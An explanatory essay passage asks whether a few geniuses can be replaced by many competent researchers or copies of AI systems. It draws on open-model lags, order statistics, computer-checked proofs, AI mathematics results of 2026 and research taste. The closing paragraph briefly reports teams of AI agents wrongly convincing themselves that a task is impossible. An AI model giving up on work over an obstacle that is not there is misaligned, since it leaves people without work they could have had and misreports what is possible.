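If a few people were essential, companies without them should fall steadily further behind. One way to test this is to compare closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still only months behind the best public closed models.

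A lag of a few months suggests that other teams can reproduce what any one company's team achieves. But the lag may understate the true gap, because companies can use a new model internally for months before they release it, and an open model may match a closed one on benchmarks but do worse on unfamiliar work.

Copying is a bigger problem for this inference. Suppose a follower matches a leader after four months. If the follower worked independently, the leader brought the advance forward by at most four months. But if the follower copied, four months is only how long copying took, and the advance might have taken years without the leader.

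A developer can skip much of the work of discovery by training a model on a strong model's answers. DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions written by R1. The model then solved 72.6% of the problems from the mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead gave the same model large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved only 47.0%.

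OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that its training data included web pages with text generated by those models, but said that it had not included them deliberately. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so rivals could not simply train on it the way DeepSeek trained its small model on R1's reasoning. Copied answers may have improved DeepSeek's starting model, but they are unlikely to account for all of R1's improvement during reinforcement learning.

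The best way to tell copying from independent progress is to look at what a follower was doing before the leader's announcement. DeepSeek's February 2024 paper is good evidence that the company would have built some kind of reasoning model anyway. The teams that beat AlexNet in 2013 are much weaker evidence of independent progress, because most had been using other methods a year earlier. Their quick success shows that many people could build such a network once they knew it was worth building, but not that they would have tried it without AlexNet.

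## Whether many competent researchers can replace a genius

The teams that beat AlexNet in 2013 could repeat a success once they had seen it. Whether enough teams like them could have achieved it first depends on how far a larger group of ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one. The earlier model of delay assumed they could do so completely, because it gave a person ten times as likely to succeed the same weight as ten ordinary groups. That assumption is about right for some kinds of work but badly wrong for others.

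### Work that a crowd can do

Work is easiest to give to a crowd when people can divide it. Each of Fei-Fei Li's online workers could label photographs without knowing what the others were doing, so doubling the number of workers would roughly halve the time. A brilliant labeller might have replaced three or four ordinary ones, but not thousands.

A problem that people can't divide may still allow many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

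1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is one in a thousand, a single researcher will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 10,000 will almost certainly succeed.

Adding researchers doesn't help when q is zero. That may happen when a result requires one person to keep a long chain of ideas in mind and see how they fit together, and nobody in the group can do it. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and had several strong young players to advise them. Kasparov won in 62 moves, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but not as well as he did. But the crowd had to agree on a single move each turn, whereas researchers can try thousands of approaches and keep whichever works.

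### The best of many draws

Suppose that research ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights fairly well. The best of 100 people chosen at random is then, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Finding someone at least 5 standard deviations above the mean takes about 3.5 million random draws on average, so a group of 10,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a person.

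| Number of people | Average level of the best | Average lead over the second best | Average level of the best if half the variation is common to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.20 | 3.4 |

A hundredfold increase from 100 people to 10,000 raises the level of the best by less than 1.4 standard deviations. Better training can do more. If it raised everybody's ability by one standard deviation, the best of 100 people would average 3.5 standard deviations above the original mean, about as high as the best of 2,600 people without the training. Routine skill and numbers are both forms of general progress, but on this assumption a field that needs one outstanding person gains a lot from routine skill and little from numbers.

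The best person's lead over the second best also shrinks as the group grows. Losing the best person therefore matters less in a large field, even though that person is more able than the best in a small one.

Heavier tails would change both results. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the share of people above a given level is inversely proportional to the square of that level. If the field is then a hundred times larger, its best person is ten times as good. The best person's percentage lead over the second best doesn't shrink as the field grows, and half the time it is at least 41%. Adding researchers would therefore do much more to produce geniuses, but it wouldn't make them easier to replace.

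Nobody knows how research ability is distributed. Lotka's counts of scientists' output have an even heavier tail than this example, but cumulative advantage can produce such a pattern among equally able people.

The formula also assumes that repeated attempts are independent, but researchers who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes, such as the belief in all-or-nothing neurons that held back work on backpropagation. If half the variation in how well people do on a problem is common to all of them, the best of 10,000 does no better on average than the best of about 190 independent people, as the last column of the table shows.

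### Why cheap checking favours numbers

Ten thousand attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one succeeded. Suppose one of 10,000 attempted proofs is correct, and reviewers wrongly accept 1% of the faulty ones. They will be left with about 100 faulty proofs and the correct one, and picking out the correct one may take as much ability as finding it. If the check never accepts a faulty proof, only the correct one remains, however bad the other 9,999 were.

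Computer-checked proof comes close to this ideal. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a proof in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that can be a small job. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page result about prime numbers whose formal statement is nine lines long.

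The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about how the primes are distributed, is an extreme example of this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models in November 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal version runs to 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

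Being able to check work easily helps a single AI system as well as a crowd of researchers. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), one observer's best guesses as of April 2026, describes AI systems completing easily checked tasks that would take the best human experts months or years. The systems made serious mistakes but recovered by noticing what didn't work. They failed more often when a task needed original ideas, or complicated methods that they couldn't build up step by step. They had made much less progress on work that is hard to check.

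### The burden of knowledge

A genius has to learn a field before advancing it, and there is more to learn every year. The economist Benjamin Jones studied this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for discoveries, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them depend on other people. Jones found signs of both in data on American inventors. Over time, inventors' age at first patent rose, and they became less likely to switch fields and more likely to work in large teams. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

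Suppose a discovery requires mastery of four fields that each take five years to learn. One person would need 20 years, while four specialists could be ready in five. But none of the specialists would know all four fields, so somebody would still have to notice how the fields connect. The chance of missing a connection is large. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs, and if every researcher knows only one field, nobody knows both fields in any pair.

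The burden of knowledge therefore increases the need for many researchers, but it doesn't make their number a perfect substitute for ability. It also makes the rare person who masters several distant fields more valuable.

AI systems carry much less of this burden. A language model trains on text from nearly every field, and each copy starts with everything the model has learned. A person needs years to learn a second field, and each new person needs years of training too.

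### AI mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test whether many competent researchers can replace a genius, because checking takes little effort and a company can run as many copies of an AI system as it can afford. The best-known case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, if they all worked the whole time.

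This looks like evidence that many competent researchers can replace a genius, but the origin of the method is disputed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up his method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Alpöge. OpenAI denied having seen that work. It also said that the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

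Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when human research came before it. If Buckmaster is right that people chose the approach and the agents carried it out, the case shows only that many agents can replace skilled work once somebody has found a promising direction. Even if OpenAI is right that the agents found the direction too, the case doesn't show that the problem needed 10,000 agents, since nobody has reported how well ten would have done.

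In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof that infinite speeds can occur with no outside force. AI also did much of that work. Alpöge contributed to two of the year's most famous results, perhaps because of unusual ability, his access to Anthropic's unreleased models, or both.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. It had obtained most of these results in almost the opposite way to the Navier–Stokes proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to the company, nearly all came from a single agent working from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of computing per result, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. An earlier set of ten results was similarly cheap; thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes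 OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten took about $2,000 of computing at the company's usual prices.

Each agent had to be good enough to solve its problem mostly alone, so large teams of agents can't explain these results. Five years earlier, AI systems had struggled with arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Running many agents still helped, because OpenAI could try about 4,000 problems and find out which were within reach. It made progress on 372 of them (9%) and counted 63% of those as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. A human mathematician can attempt only a few hard problems in a career and may choose the wrong ones.

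Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level.

### Search or new ideas

Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which is some evidence against the idea that these systems succeed mainly by trying a huge number of possibilities. Counterexamples would suit that approach, because a single case is enough to refute a general claim and is often easy to check. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

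One of the counterexamples doesn't look much like brute-force search either. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, rules that turn each point of a space into another point. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks. A short proof can come from a long search, so its length doesn't reveal how Claude found it, but the solution evidently did not consist of thousands of separate pieces of work.

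The best evidence of originality comes from specialists. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the proof used a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

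Other important results relied more on combining existing ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems "could not be farther apart". Specialists tend to miss this sort of connection, partly because of the burden of knowledge.

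OpenAI's 199-page result on primes also depended on combining existing methods. Mathematicians knew that certain points related to the primes lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that none lie in the outer eighth on either side. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues say that the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also includes a new technique. One mathematician called the result "complete science fiction". A combination of known methods can therefore be as important, and as hard for people to find, as a wholly new idea.

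### The pace compared with earlier decades

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in about six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half remained unsolved a century after they were proposed. At that rate, one problem on a list of 100 would be resolved about every year and a half, and 32 resolutions in six months is about 90 times as fast. If the recent pace continued, half of the remaining problems would be resolved within 11 months.

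The two lists are different, and AI Impacts warns that its data may be biased, since people forget some conjectures and remember others because they were solved. The recent pace may also slow once AI systems have solved the problems that suit them best. But no plausible correction would remove a gap this large. If a few people had solved 32 of these problems in six months, historians would call them geniuses.

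### The Fields medallists' objection

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, which they said harms mathematics. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for mathematicians' real goal, understanding.

Famous conjectures became famous partly because working on them forced mathematicians to develop theories that were useful elsewhere. A correct proof that nobody understands settles the question but may teach people very little. If someone's main achievement was to give others a better way of thinking, counting solved problems leaves out most of it. The count also leaves out the work of posing the problems, and OpenAI's 4,000 problems came from generations of people who had judged them worth solving.

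Aaronson thinks that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 results, they could use them for many other things, some of them practical. Understanding would then be delayed rather than lost. There are early signs that the results are useful for further work. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on primes, and the proof about solving equations in fractions, another major result, relies on two more papers from that release. This shows that AI systems can build on their own results, but not that people have learned much from them, which is what the medallists care about.

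The objection limits what the 2026 results can show about genius. AI systems can now match or exceed exceptional people at answering well-defined questions. There is much weaker evidence that they can choose good questions or create theories that reorganise a field.

### Research taste

In AI research, checking an idea usually takes an experiment, and experiments can be slow and expensive, so it's important to choose the right ones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. The model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company set up its experiments sooner, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

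The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of about 3.7. Taste rises by the same factor with each standard deviation, so the best of 100 researchers would have a taste of around 2.9 and the best of 10,000 around 5.1. Having 100 times as many researchers therefore less than doubles the best one's taste.

Taste directly multiplies the value of a company's experiments, but in the model's standard settings, coding output grows only with the square root of the number of coders. If coding were the only limit, matching a 3.7-fold advantage in taste would take about 14 times as many coders. In practice it would take even more, because experiments also need computing power.

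A star researcher matters more when others follow their advice. The model averages the taste of everyone doing research. In a company of 1,000 researchers, replacing an average one with someone who has 3.7 times the average taste would raise the company's average by only about a quarter of 1%. If that person chose all the experiments, the company's taste would more than triple. Real laboratories are presumably somewhere in between, since senior researchers direct other people's work but don't make every decision. The figure of 3.7 is also mostly an informed guess, so the model quantifies the case for exceptional people but doesn't prove it.

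Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains why many very good researchers may be a poor substitute for a star when computing power is scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them, and a star from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two. The example depends on that overlap, which is again the problem of dependent attempts. Additional researchers would help more if they noticed different things.

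Pay is a poor measure of how much more able star researchers are, partly because they influence such large budgets. Epoch AI adds that small differences in ability can produce large gaps in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several lesser performers can't replace that person. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the "superstar effect". For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but most people can't name the runner-up.

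Taste is difficult to measure even among experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to score proposals for research on AI safety. At first, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences and the analysis kept only their confident judgements. Estimated agreement was 77% on the final test's 92 pairs, which had clear differences in score.

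The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of those pairs, and almost all the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Because there were few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The experts could also be wrong, and they often disagreed with each other. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance here, but its research taste was about as good as that of human experts in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, which used problems where the results could be checked. AI systems may therefore develop taste sooner in fields that give clear feedback.

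### Competent workers or geniuses

AI systems already do a lot of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Google DeepMind's covers only code changes and Anthropic's covers all research and development. A person could also have contributed to the work that Claude led.

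So far, these systems resemble a very large number of competent workers more than a few great scientists. They write code, run experiments and fix errors, while people still make most of the important choices. In April 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI's help has since become much more valuable.

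Running more AI researchers may not remove those limits. Forethought expects that once AI can do all of AI research, a company could run many more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They would still have to share a fixed amount of computing power and wait for training runs that can take months, although better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and training. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even with millions of virtual researchers. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the previous result, a laboratory can complete only 12 in a year, however many researchers it has, so choosing them well would matter more.

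In mathematics, AI systems can fill the role of both the genius and the many competent researchers. A single agent can now solve problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve for decades, and a company can run thousands of such agents at once. Human genius is scarce because nobody can copy it. If a company could copy an AI system with exceptional ability, it would mostly not have to choose between a few geniuses and many competent workers.

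But the copies share the same strengths and blind spots. If 90% of the variation in their performance on a problem is common to all of them, the best of 10,000 copies does only about as well as the best of five or six independent researchers. *My picture of the present in AI* describes teams of agents becoming convinced of something false, such as that a task is impossible. Adding even one person who knew little about the task could help a great deal, because that person might notice a mistake that all the agents had made.
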